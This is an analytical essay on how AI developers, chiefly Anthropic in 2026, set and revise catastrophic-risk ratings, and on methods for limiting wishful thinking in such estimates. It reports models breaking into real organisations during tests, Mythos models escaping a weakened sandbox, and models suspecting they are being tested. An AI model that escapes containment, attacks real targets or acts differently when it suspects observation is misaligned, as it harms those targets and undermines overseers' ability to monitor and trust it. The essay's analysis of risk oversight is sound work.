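Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. It still raised its February rating from "very low" to "low", on the grounds that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, identifies this as the rating for known, rather than novel, chemical and biological weapons.

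These conclusions are consistent. Suppose a reviewer thought there was a 20% chance that Anthropic's safeguards had several serious gaps, and a gap like this one is five times as likely to be found if they do as if they don't. Finding this gap should raise her estimate to 56%. Finding no misuse during this gap is good news about this gap, but it hardly affects the estimate for gaps that nobody has found. A company inclined to wishful thinking could have reported only the lack of misuse and left its rating unchanged.

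The February estimate was too low partly because the people who wrote it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. They may simply have forgotten the platforms. Wishful thinking can also affect where people look for risks, but nothing Anthropic has published shows whether it did here.

### What the incidents were evidence of

A series of incidents became public between July and September 2026, most of which had happened during cybersecurity tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists most of the incidents. A letter from the office of US Rep. Greg Casar describes another, which the UK government's AI Security Institute had disclosed.

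| Disclosed | What happened | Bearing on Anthropic's August rating |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face | Indirect: another developer's models |
| 30 July | Claude models broke into three organisations during tests | Direct |
| 4 August | Agents running on Mythos 5 targeted real people and organisations during a British test | Direct: one of the models Anthropic was rating |
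| 5 August | Meta's Muse broke into another company during a test | Indirect |
| 9 September | Anthropic described the January incident with Opus 4.6 | Direct, but too late for the rating and about an older model |
| 18 September | Google's Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May | Indirect, and too late |
| 28 September | AI agents of uncertain origin tried to break into a Canadian government website | Little, and too late |

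Even the direct evidence is ambiguous. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. A model with harmless goals and one with dangerous goals might both attack targets they believed were simulated. The likelihood ratio between harmless and dangerous goals could therefore be close to one, unless a model continued after seeing signs that its targets were real. The incidents were still strong evidence that Anthropic sometimes could not contain and monitor its models.

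According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic at first told Congress that the misconfiguration was the best explanation and that the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from that account. The first explanation was more convenient for the company, though it could still be partly right. Casar complained that outsiders could not check such claims. Anthropic had assured him that its normal safeguards would have prevented the behaviour, but withheld the logs needed to test this.

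The British incident involved Mythos 5 itself, but Anthropic had still not assessed the incident records by 9 September. It had raised the rating in August before studying some of the most relevant evidence. That may have been sensible, since a serious incident of unknown cause is a reason to be less sure.

The table lists events by the date they were disclosed, and some happened much earlier. Gemini's break-ins happened in May, but Google disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. One company's disclosure can also prompt others to search their records, as OpenAI's did at Anthropic. So the bad news from July to September does not show that models had suddenly begun to behave worse. A reader who took each headline as new evidence of a worsening trend would have become too pessimistic.

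### Why the rating rose in August

A company can raise a risk rating without contradicting itself because it is less certain, as Anthropic did in August, even if its argument for the old rating still stands. Suppose a team's argument implies a risk of 0.1%, the team is 95% sure that the argument is sound, and the risk is 5% if it is not. The overall estimate is about 0.35%. If a run of surprises lowers the team's confidence in the argument to 80%, the estimate roughly triples to about 1.1%, although the argument still implies 0.1%.

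Fear of blame could also explain the increase, since a company that published "very low" again after several weeks of alarming headlines would have looked careless. Anthropic did have new evidence about its own models and monitoring, which makes an honest change of mind plausible, but the published record is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning better than its facts. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

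One way to check for bias is to see whether good news lowers the rating as readily as bad news raised it. The rating stayed at "low" after good news in November from a test of Anthropic's models. Anthropic ran them through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for testing software. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 had gone outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security.

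Anthropic had a good reason not to lower its risk rating. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, which makes good test results less informative. But if Mythos 5.2 still escaped 21% of the time when it suspected nothing, and never when it suspected a test, it would have had to be suspicious in about 85% of the scenarios to explain the whole improvement. Some of the improvement is probably real. The new model was also more capable, though, including at acting covertly, and Anthropic's scale is so coarse that the improvement and the added capability could easily cancel out.

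Anthropic argued for the November rating by describing only what had changed since its last full report, an approach that carries its own risk. thezvi accepts that frequent releases make this more or less necessary, and tentatively agrees with "low", but fears that Anthropic will dismiss each small change and keep relying on an old argument after it has stopped being credible. NASA's engineers made much the same mistake with the shuttle's seals.

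### What insiders said

People at Anthropic disagreed about the August rating. The company had Mythos 5 review a draft of the report, with access to internal messages and documents, and published the review. According to the review, the decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, and one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair. A model's summary of an internal disagreement is weak evidence of what people believed, but the company had little reason to publish this one if it was wrong.

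The sharpest public warnings came from people who had left. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". thezvi notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction and mainly objects to the culture. His resignation is therefore not direct evidence that OpenAI's published findings understated the risk. thezvi considers the Astra system card, which Robinson led, alarming enough for anyone who reads it carefully.

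Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, had also worked at OpenAI. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of moving irresponsibly towards AI that can improve itself. When Anthropic went public in November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take the time needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and said the company would not yield to commercial or political pressure. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU.

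In the same post on safety culture, thezvi describes Anthropic staff who, by contrast, expect to "muddle through" because they think they run things better than their competitors. That belief flatters them, but that alone does not make it false.

People who resign are not a random sample of staff. Leaving a well-paid job means giving up good pay, which suggests that the people who do it mean what they say. Their departure also changes the average opinion on the team. Suppose five members of a team of 20 put a risk at 10% and the other 15 put it at 1%, for an average of 3.25%. If three of the more worried members leave, the average falls to about 2.1%, although nobody has changed their mind. Internal surveys before and after they left would seem to show growing confidence that the risk is low.

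### Changes in what the ratings measured

Anthropic also changed what it was rating. In February it called this threat "sabotage" and included the possibility that models would "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". In April it excluded honest mistakes. It also considered six routes to harm instead of eight, partly because Mythos Preview was not on general release. By August it had returned to eight routes and renamed the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings", but thezvi notes that it still excluded honest mistakes. The April rating rose even though a narrower definition should cover less risk, so the increase might have been larger under February's definition.

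In August, Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people make such weapons, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic reported that its models might help significantly but did not meet the new threshold. A finding of "not reached" in August is therefore not comparable with the same finding in February.

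Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows that a finding can change quickly without any news about a model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That threshold includes a doubling of the company's rate of progress. According to thezvi, METR had also estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

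A few days later, Anthropic stated in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that using the model internally did not double the company's rate of progress. The day after the release, it told investors that it had met that threshold. Both statements could be true, because the threshold applies when Anthropic either observes or expects the faster progress, and the company explained that it was relying on what it expected from future models. Someone who saw only the change from "not met" to "met" might think that something alarming had happened overnight.

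Anthropic's next major decision did not follow from a higher risk rating either. Soon after its shares began trading, the company postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, Amodei said the delay was a precaution and that no safety incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. If that is right, Anthropic had become more cautious while its estimate of the risk stayed the same. The shares rose 8%, which was good news for the company but not evidence about deployment risk.

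A series of published ratings can show what a company was willing to say and when it publicly changed its mind. It can show how new evidence changed the estimate only if the models and definitions stay the same. Anthropic came closest to this in August, when it revised its February rating for biological and chemical risk. The revised rating covered the same models and period, and the main change was in what the company knew. Re-rating Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview for misalignment, using the original definitions and everything learned since, would show how much of the August increase came from the incidents and how much from newer models.

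## Asking for estimates in ways that limit drift

Outsiders cannot tell from a published rating how much each piece of news moved it. A developer could find out by having its team record in advance how much each kind of news should matter. It could also keep irrelevant news from its estimators, or ask them the question differently. Researchers have tried versions of these methods on volunteers, forecasters and forensic examiners, but apparently not on AI developers' staff.

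### Likelihood ratios before the news

A team that chooses a likelihood ratio after hearing the news can settle on a convenient one without noticing. Choosing the ratio beforehand gives it less opportunity to do so. Before a launch, the team lists the news it might receive over the next eight weeks. For each item, it writes down how probable the news would be if the deployment were dangerous and how probable if it were safe. When the news arrives, someone uses the ratio of those two probabilities to update the team's risk estimate.

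Suppose the team starts at 2%. Eight weeks pass without a major incident, sales break records, and an outside tester finds a serious fault.

| News | Probability if dangerous | Probability if safe | Likelihood ratio | Change in log-odds | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No major incident in eight weeks | 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 1.8% |
| Record sales | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1.8% |
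| Outside tester finds a serious fault | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | +1.39 | 6.9% |

The warranted estimate is about 6.9%. If the team says 1% when someone asks for its overall judgement, its drift is the gap between the two, about 2 in log-odds. To justify 1%, the team would need further evidence that is about seven times as probable if the deployment is safe as if it is dangerous. A reviewer can ask what that evidence is, and the team may have a good answer, such as that the fault exists only in a version nobody uses. But the same ratios would have given 0.9% if the tester had found nothing, so the reviewer might also suspect that the team ignored the tester's finding.

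The gap covers only what happened after the team wrote down 2%, so it would not reveal wishful thinking that had already lowered that figure.

The team also has to define "serious fault" beforehand. Otherwise it could accept the ratio of 4 and then decide that the fault was minor, much as some people at NASA decided that a cracked turbine blade was not a failure. Someone outside the team should apply the definition.

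Unforeseen news is a bigger problem. Anthropic's staff could hardly have written down a ratio in advance for finding that the biological filters had been off on the contractor platforms, but a broad category such as "we discover that a safeguard was not running" would have covered it. Another option is to describe the investigation to a colleague who hasn't heard the result and ask how probable each possible result would be if the system were dangerous and if it were safe.

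### News that overlaps

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the items are independent given whether the deployment is dangerous. Suppose a second tester also reports a serious fault. If the two testers worked independently and were equally reliable, the estimate should rise from 6.9% to about 23%. If the second repeated the first one's tests on the same model, the second report was almost certain to agree, so the estimate should barely move. The team can allow for this by estimating the second tester's probabilities given that the first has already reported a fault.

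Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that most current models of AI risk assume independence, rarely with good reason. They were mainly concerned with quantities inside the models. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. The same problem applies to items of news, and it grows quickly as the list gets longer. Ten items form 45 pairs, and the items in any pair might overlap. If each item either happens or doesn't, a team that assumes independence needs 20 probabilities, while a team that allows for every possible dependence needs 2,046. A short list of clearly separate items is more practical.

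According to Bolte and Fan, people may also neglect the correlation between pieces of welcome news to keep a flattering belief. The effect disappeared when the question had nothing to do with the participants' self-image. It was also too small to produce a significant asymmetry in what people believed about their own IQ test results, so accounting for this correlation would probably remove only a little motivated drift.

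### Ratios can be biased too

The people who write the ratios also want the deployment to be safe. Thaler found that people's trust in a source depends partly on whether they like its message. If a team writes its ratios before a tester reports, the findings can't affect how much it trusts that tester, but it may already know that the tester tends to be critical.

Suppose the team doubles its estimate of the tester's false alarm rate, from 0.15 to 0.30. The ratio for a serious fault falls from 4 to 2, and the final estimate falls from 6.9% to 3.6%. A clean report also becomes slightly less reassuring, because a tester who often raises false alarms is less likely to give a safe system a clean report. A more determined team could avoid that by claiming that the tester catches 99% of dangerous systems but raises false alarms for half of safe ones. A fault would then bring the estimate to only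 3.5%, while a clean report would cut it to 0.04%.

But a false alarm rate of one half is a factual claim that a reviewer can check against the tester's record on other systems. The team also couldn't plausibly have reached 1% by adjusting the tester's ratio alone, because it would have had to claim beforehand that testers find serious faults nearly twice as often in safe systems as in dangerous ones.

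Ratios given honestly may still be poor guesses, especially for a new kind of test. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to make informed judgements without data to calibrate on. A team that cannot choose between ratios of 2 and 8 for the tester's report could write down both, which would give a final estimate between 3.6% and 12.9%, a wide range that still excludes 1%.

### Do people keep to what they said?

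The best reason to ask early comes from an experiment in which people updated very differently after good and bad news (Kozakiewicz, 2024, *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*). Kozakiewicz's comparison with hypothetical signals suggests that the feelings the news produced were partly responsible. If so, a team will probably judge the strength of a bad result more accurately before it has one.

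Lilley and Wheaton (2023), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, tested promises against behaviour more directly, using political beliefs on subjects such as police shootings, climate change and gun control. They asked people how their beliefs would change if they learned certain facts, and compared the answers with how beliefs changed when people did learn them. UCLA Anderson Review reports that people said the information would change their minds, but "in actuality, no such thing happens".

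The comparison supports using advance statements to detect drift, though some of the gap may come from people exaggerating how open-minded they are. Developers would most want to know whether such statements also prevent drift. Lilley and Wheaton planned to test whether answering the hypothetical questions first makes people less biased afterwards. Without evidence that it does, a team should assume that its members will still drift and that someone will have to compare their estimates with the arithmetic.

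The psychologist Philip Tetlock made a similar comparison with experts on world politics. He divided them into "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big idea. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes whose forecasts were wrong changed their beliefs by about 59% of the prescribed amount, and hedgehogs by only 19%. In some exercises the hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. In the example above, the estimate starts at 2% and should rise by 4.9 percentage points. A team of foxes might raise it to 4.9%, and a team of hedgehogs only to 2.9%. These experts had reputations to protect, as AI developers do, but Tetlock's figures describe only reactions to being wrong, which is one kind of unwelcome news.

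There is also evidence that thinking about hypothetical news makes people's estimates worse. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) asked participants how likely it was that a coloured ball came from one of two bags. One group answered after seeing the ball. A second group said beforehand what they would believe after a blue ball and after an orange one, and their answers were about a third further from the correct figures than the first group's. A third group considered only one hypothetical colour, and their errors were more than 50% larger than the first group's. Aina and colleagues also asked economists to predict the outcome, and most expected answering in advance to reduce bias or make no difference.

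Nobody had a reason to prefer either colour, so motives cannot explain this result. It also makes Kozakiewicz's findings harder to interpret, because hypothetical and real news can produce different beliefs even when neither is pleasant. But it does not easily explain what Lilley and Wheaton found, because their participants predicted that they would react more strongly than they did, while Aina and colleagues' participants reacted too weakly to hypothetical news.

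The participants knew how many balls of each colour were in each bag, so their mistakes came from turning known probabilities into a final belief. A team should therefore write down likelihoods, such as "0.60 if dangerous, 0.15 if safe", instead of an updated estimate, such as "we would go up to 5%", and use a calculator for that step. The experiment does not show how well people judge the likelihoods themselves, which is the harder task for an AI developer.

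### Forecasts that depend on an event

Some forecasters skip the ratios and state what the risk would be if a particular event happened. The best-known example in AI safety is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Each estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained a new ability and for others in which governments and companies had taken precautions.

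| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with AI safeguards and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

The second and third figures are hard to reconcile. AI that enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus would seem more directly dangerous than AI that scored highly on a test. The difference is small and could be noise, or the experts may have thought the test covered viruses worse than influenza. People who answer a series of hypothetical questions may also give inconsistent answers, as Aina and colleagues found with coloured balls.

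According to a TIME article republished by Wish Pittsburgh, the experts answered between December 2024 and February 2025 and did not know that researchers were already testing AI on the virology questions. Most participants expected AI to match the best team only after 2030. In April 2025, results showed that OpenAI's model o3 had already done so. The institute dates this to the months after the survey, so the experts were making a real forecast. But it happened at least five years earlier than most of them expected.

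Taken literally, the median expert's answers implied that the estimate should now rise from 0.3% to about 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the institute later surveyed a different group, whose median estimate was again 0.3%. That survey began in August 2025 or later, after o3's result. Its question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so for the same level of danger the estimate should, if anything, have been higher.

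The second group may have been less worried to begin with, or may have given AI companies credit for new safeguards. The virology test may also have come to seem less important once AI had passed it, which could be a sensible reassessment or drift. Only asking the original experts again could show whether they kept to their forecasts.

Parry and colleagues questioned the same people twice about a later trial. The nonprofit Active Site had randomly assigned 153 novices to do eight weeks of laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Before the results were out, 77 forecasters predicted them and said how various possible results would change their estimates of outbreak risk.

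| Novices who completed all three core tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant, so most forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

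It is hard to say whether that was enough. The 30 who did not change their estimates may have thought the trial revealed little about outbreaks, or they may have disregarded a result that showed they were wrong. It would help to compare how much each person changed her estimate with how much she had said she would, but Parry and colleagues' summary compares only medians and counts. As a group, the forecasters thought such trials were relevant. They said the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without.

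The two studies show that researchers can collect conditional forecasts about very small risks and return to the same people once the results are known. Neither study tested valence-driven drift. The forecasters did not work for the companies whose models they were judging, and the studies were not designed to measure how welcome the forecasters found each result.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, propose that opposing schools of thought negotiate "Bayesian reputational bets", in effect agreeing beforehand how much each should change its mind after a given result. At an AI developer, the more worried and less worried members of a team could agree how much each should lower its risk estimate if a test found no problems. Each side would have a reason to object to terms that favoured the other.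 This is only a proposal, and nobody appears to have tried it at a developer.

### Keeping irrelevant news from the estimator

Keeping irrelevant news from the people making estimates may limit drift. In the Siena experiment, the pull towards 50% disappeared when a "no new clue" message replaced the irrelevant clues, though those clues were neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Albertazzi and colleagues compare this filtering with that of American courts, which exclude irrelevant evidence partly because it may confuse or prejudice the people deciding a case. Hiding irrelevant news that is pleasant or unpleasant ought to help too, since meaningless gains and losses moved beliefs in Kieren and Weber's experiment. But all their participants saw the payoffs, so the experiment did not test whether hiding them works.

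A developer could keep the launch date, sales figures, share price and press coverage out of the material it gives to estimators. Sales do affect the total risk of a deployment, so the estimators should learn how many people use the system, but only after they record how likely a dangerous flaw is.

Forensic laboratories have a similar procedure, called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner studies the fingerprint or DNA from the crime scene and records what she sees and how sure she is before she looks at the suspect's sample. She may revise her first analysis afterward, but she has to document the change. A colleague who knows the rest of the case holds back facts she doesn't need, such as a confession.

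The psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues showed why this might be necessary. In a 2006 study, they gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. They led the examiners to believe that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings. Four of the five changed their answer. In 2011, Dror and Greg Hampikian gave DNA evidence from a real rape case to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. The original analysts knew that another suspect had accused the man whose DNA they were comparing, and had concluded that he could not be excluded as a contributor. Only one of the 17 agreed.

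Both studies are small, and they are stronger evidence that context can sway experts than that staged release prevents this. The context in the studies also suggested a particular answer, whereas record sales are only pleasant news, so the results concern suggestion more than valence. Still, fingerprint examiners are trained professionals judging real evidence, so they resemble safety evaluators more closely than people guessing the colour of a ball do.

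An AI developer could give estimators its evidence in stages. They would first read test transcripts without the model's name, then learn about the safeguards, and finally learn about the scale of the deployment, recording an estimate after each stage. If the estimate fell sharply between two stages, a reviewer would know which information had caused it.

Withholding details like the launch date would work better with outside estimators, because staff would find it hard not to know when their own product launches. Whoever decides which details are irrelevant may also want a particular estimate. Even the launch date could be relevant if it showed that testing had been rushed. A list of everything withheld would let a reviewer check those decisions later.

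### How to put the question

Question design takes less work than any of these procedures, but it is also the least tested against motivated drift. The heading in Anthropic's 16-person survey, which mentioned capabilities that the company did not expect to see, is an obvious example of wording to avoid. A developer could also test its wording by asking half its staff how likely the system is to cause a defined harm, and the other half how likely it is not to. If the two groups' answers did not add up to about 100%, the wording would be influencing them. This test would not measure the effect of the staff's wishes, which would presumably be the same in both halves.

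The scale has to reach well below 1%. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and three quarters put it at 1% or less. Anthropic's lowest option ran from 0% to 50%, which would have hidden nearly all of this variation. Even an "under 1%" option would have grouped together people whose estimates differed by a factor of 200. A scale with steps of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and so on, each about 2.3 in log-odds, would separate them. The example team's drift of 2 might be barely visible on this scale, but a change from 5% to 3% probably would not be. Letting people write in any number would preserve smaller changes.

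The options on a scale can influence the answers. In 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. When most of the options were for more than two and a half hours, 37.5% of people said they watched that much. When most were for less, only 16.2% did. People seem to assume that the middle of a scale is normal. A risk scale with five options below 1% might therefore lower estimates as well as record them more precisely. Using the same scale every time would at least make estimates comparable over time, and an open question would avoid suggesting a range.

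Collecting answers privately before any discussion protects against people copying each other or deferring to the boss. Parry and colleagues' forecasters saw both the trial's results and one another's predictions before answering a second time, and their second estimates were much closer together. Some may have learned from the results and others may have moved towards the group, but nobody can tell how many did each. A developer could avoid this uncertainty by collecting new estimates after the news but before showing anyone their colleagues' answers. However, privacy does little to reduce sincere bias, the kind Moore and colleagues found in their auditing experiment.

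If a developer questions its staff again, it should ask everyone the same questions, whatever they first said. Unlike Anthropic, Parry and colleagues invited everyone back, so they could find the nine forecasters who had become more worried. If there are too many people to question twice, a random sample would do. An interviewer who doesn't know the first answers cannot press the worried staff harder than the others, and publishing both sets of answers would let outsiders see who had changed their answers and in which direction. These steps correct the bias that comes from questioning only some people again, but they don't correct wishful thinking.

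## Scoring, group procedures and outside review

People who write likelihood ratios in advance may still want a particular answer. A developer could pay them for accuracy, combine their judgements with other people's, or ask outsiders or an AI system instead. Most of the evidence on these methods again comes from people who were not judging the safety of their own product.

### Paying for honest probabilities

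The simplest scheme would pay a forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever happened, but this would reward her for understating small risks. If the most she can earn is $100 and she thinks a harm is 1% likely, she expects to earn $98.02 if she reports 1% and $99 if she reports 0%. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. *U-Calibration* (2023) defines a strictly proper rule as one under which a forecaster's expected penalty is smallest only when she reports the probability she believes.

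Two such rules are in common use:

quadratic penalty = (outcome − reported probability)²

logarithmic penalty = −ln(probability given to what happened)

The outcome is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not. Under the quadratic rule (the Brier score), a wrong report increases the expected penalty by the square of the error. If the true risk is 1% and a forecaster reports 0.1%, the increase is 0.009 squared, or 0.000081. With $1,000 at stake, understating the risk tenfold costs her about 8 cents on average.

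| True risk 1% | Reports 1% | Reports 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty if no harm occurs | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Quadratic penalty if harm occurs | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Expected quadratic penalty | 0.00990 | 0.00998 |
| Logarithmic penalty if no harm occurs | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Logarithmic penalty if harm occurs | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Expected logarithmic penalty | 0.056 | 0.070 |

The logarithmic rule does better here because the understatement raises the expected penalty by 25%, compared with less than 1% under the other rule. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones. But nearly all of the extra penalty comes in the one case in a hundred where the harm occurs. In the other 99, the person who said 0.1% scores better under both rules, and after ten deployments she has a 90% chance of being ahead. Seismologists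 have the same problem. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) notes that when more than 99% of cases end without an event, the smallest forecast is likely to be preferred.

Changing the scoring rule does not help much, because a quiet period contains little evidence about a rare harm and no rule can add to it. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) objects that the usual rules treat "it happened" and "it did not happen" as interchangeable, and proposes an asymmetric rule for earthquake forecasts. Forecasters receive one minus their forecast probability whatever happens, plus the logarithm of that probability (a negative number) if there is an earthquake. In the example, understating the risk lowers the expected score by 0.0140 under this rule, compared with 0.0141 under the logarithmic rule.

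A more basic limit is that scoring rules reward people for reporting what they believe, and someone who has sincerely convinced herself that the risk is 0.1% expects the best score from reporting 0.1%. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) makes the general point that strictly proper rules encourage honesty but don't guarantee a good forecast.

Paying people for accuracy might still make them think harder, but the evidence is mixed. Bullock and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found that small payments for correct answers greatly narrowed the gap between what Democrats and Republicans said about political facts, so part of the gap reflected party loyalty rather than belief. In Zimmermann's experiments on intelligence tests, rewards for accuracy also weakened the tendency to forget bad feedback. But Engelmann and colleagues found that higher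 rewards did not significantly reduce wishful thinking about electric shocks, and the mock litigants in Babcock and Loewenstein's experiments favoured their own side despite a bonus for accuracy. Payment seems to help most when people already know the answer or can retrieve it, which a developer's staff cannot do for the probability of a hidden flaw.

Incentives meant to reward accuracy can make answers worse. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016) warns that proper scoring rules typically distort the answers of people who dislike risk. Economists address this by rewarding better forecasts with a higher chance of winning a fixed prize instead of more money. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a widely used rule of this type. People who received clear information about the incentives reported less truthfully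 than people who did not, and their errors were towards the middle of the scale. For a team whose honest answer is 1%, that would mean overstating the risk. A developer that pays for accuracy might therefore get more truthful estimates by telling staff that honest answers earn the most, without explaining the formula.

### Questions that resolve soon

A developer can get more from scoring by asking about events that are less rare and will soon be settled. For example, it could ask whether an outside tester will get past the biological filters within 30 days, or whether monitoring will detect an agent outside its permitted network this month.

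Suppose 50 such events each have an independent 30% chance of happening, and an optimist gives each 10%. Someone who says 30% then has about a 92% chance of getting the better quadratic score. But if 50 deployments each carry a 1% risk, someone who says 0.1% still has a 60% chance of beating someone who says 1%. Questions that resolve quickly may also produce less bias, since Drobner's participants updated neutrally when they expected to learn the truth soon.

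The main weakness of scoring is that it can check forecasts only when someone will observe the outcome. If people are realistic about questions whose answers will show whether they were right, and hopeful about questions that will never be settled, a good record on the first kind is poor evidence of accuracy on the second. A forecaster could correctly estimate how often testers get past the filters and still assume, because it suits her, that getting past them almost never leads to an attack. Estimates that can't be scored need some other kind of scrutiny.

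Staff can also influence some of the outcomes they forecast. An engineer who has forecast a month without incidents has a small reason not to report one, so the person who decides whether an incident occurred should be someone who made no forecast about it.

### Delphi panels

In a Delphi study, experts answer privately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The aim is to let them learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most senior.

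*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round expert survey run between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 finished all three rounds. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers and the written reasons for them, and could revise their own answers.

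On average, the panel gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody added new safeguards, and 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030, though with much stricter definitions of catastrophe.

The panel was probably biased towards alarm, if it was biased at all. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and each person rated only the risks she specialised in. Feedback cannot correct a bias shared by the people who give it. A developer's staff would have the same problem in the other direction. Averaging 25 independent estimates cuts their random error to a fifth but does not reduce a bias that all 25 people share. If the second round also brings the answers closer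 together, the biased figure will look more certain.

The panel's overall estimate depends heavily on how the organisers combine the answers. The panel disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, and the published figures are means. If four fifths of a panel say 5% and the rest say 70%, the mean is 18%, an estimate that no one on the panel gave.

The study had no comparison group that answered three times without feedback, so it does not test the Delphi method. The form was also pre-filled with people's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. Better evidence comes from a review by Rowe and Wright (1999), *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi groups were more accurate than the plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Those studies mostly used questions in which nobody had a strong stake, so the results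 apply more to ordinary error than to wishful thinking.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a variant in which experts talk to each other. Each expert researches the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess. The group then compares answers and discusses the differences. Each member privately answers again, and an organiser averages the second answers. Hemming and colleagues (2018) tried it with 76 people who predicted conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones, and discussion improved both, partly because it revealed that people had read the questions differently.

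Discussion would have helped with Anthropic's staff survey, where some respondents apparently had a different threshold in mind. But discussion can also let a persuasive optimist win over everyone else. Answering privately afterwards does not protect people from a comforting argument, which is what members of a group like the one Bénabou describes most want to hear. Including several outsiders would make an objection more likely.

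### Looking for reasons to be wrong

Other procedures are meant to change how people think before they give an estimate. In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team imagines that its project has already failed disastrously. Each member spends a few minutes writing down why, and the team then reads out the reasons one at a time. This lets people raise concerns that would otherwise seem disloyal, and they can even seem clever for doing so.

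Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked people to assess a plan for a flu epidemic, and found that a premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did. Because a premortem only lowers confidence, it would improve the judgement of a complacent team but worsen that of an overly frightened one. It is probably less useful for setting the final probability than for finding routes to harm that nobody had considered, such as the contractor platforms that Anthropic left out of its February report.

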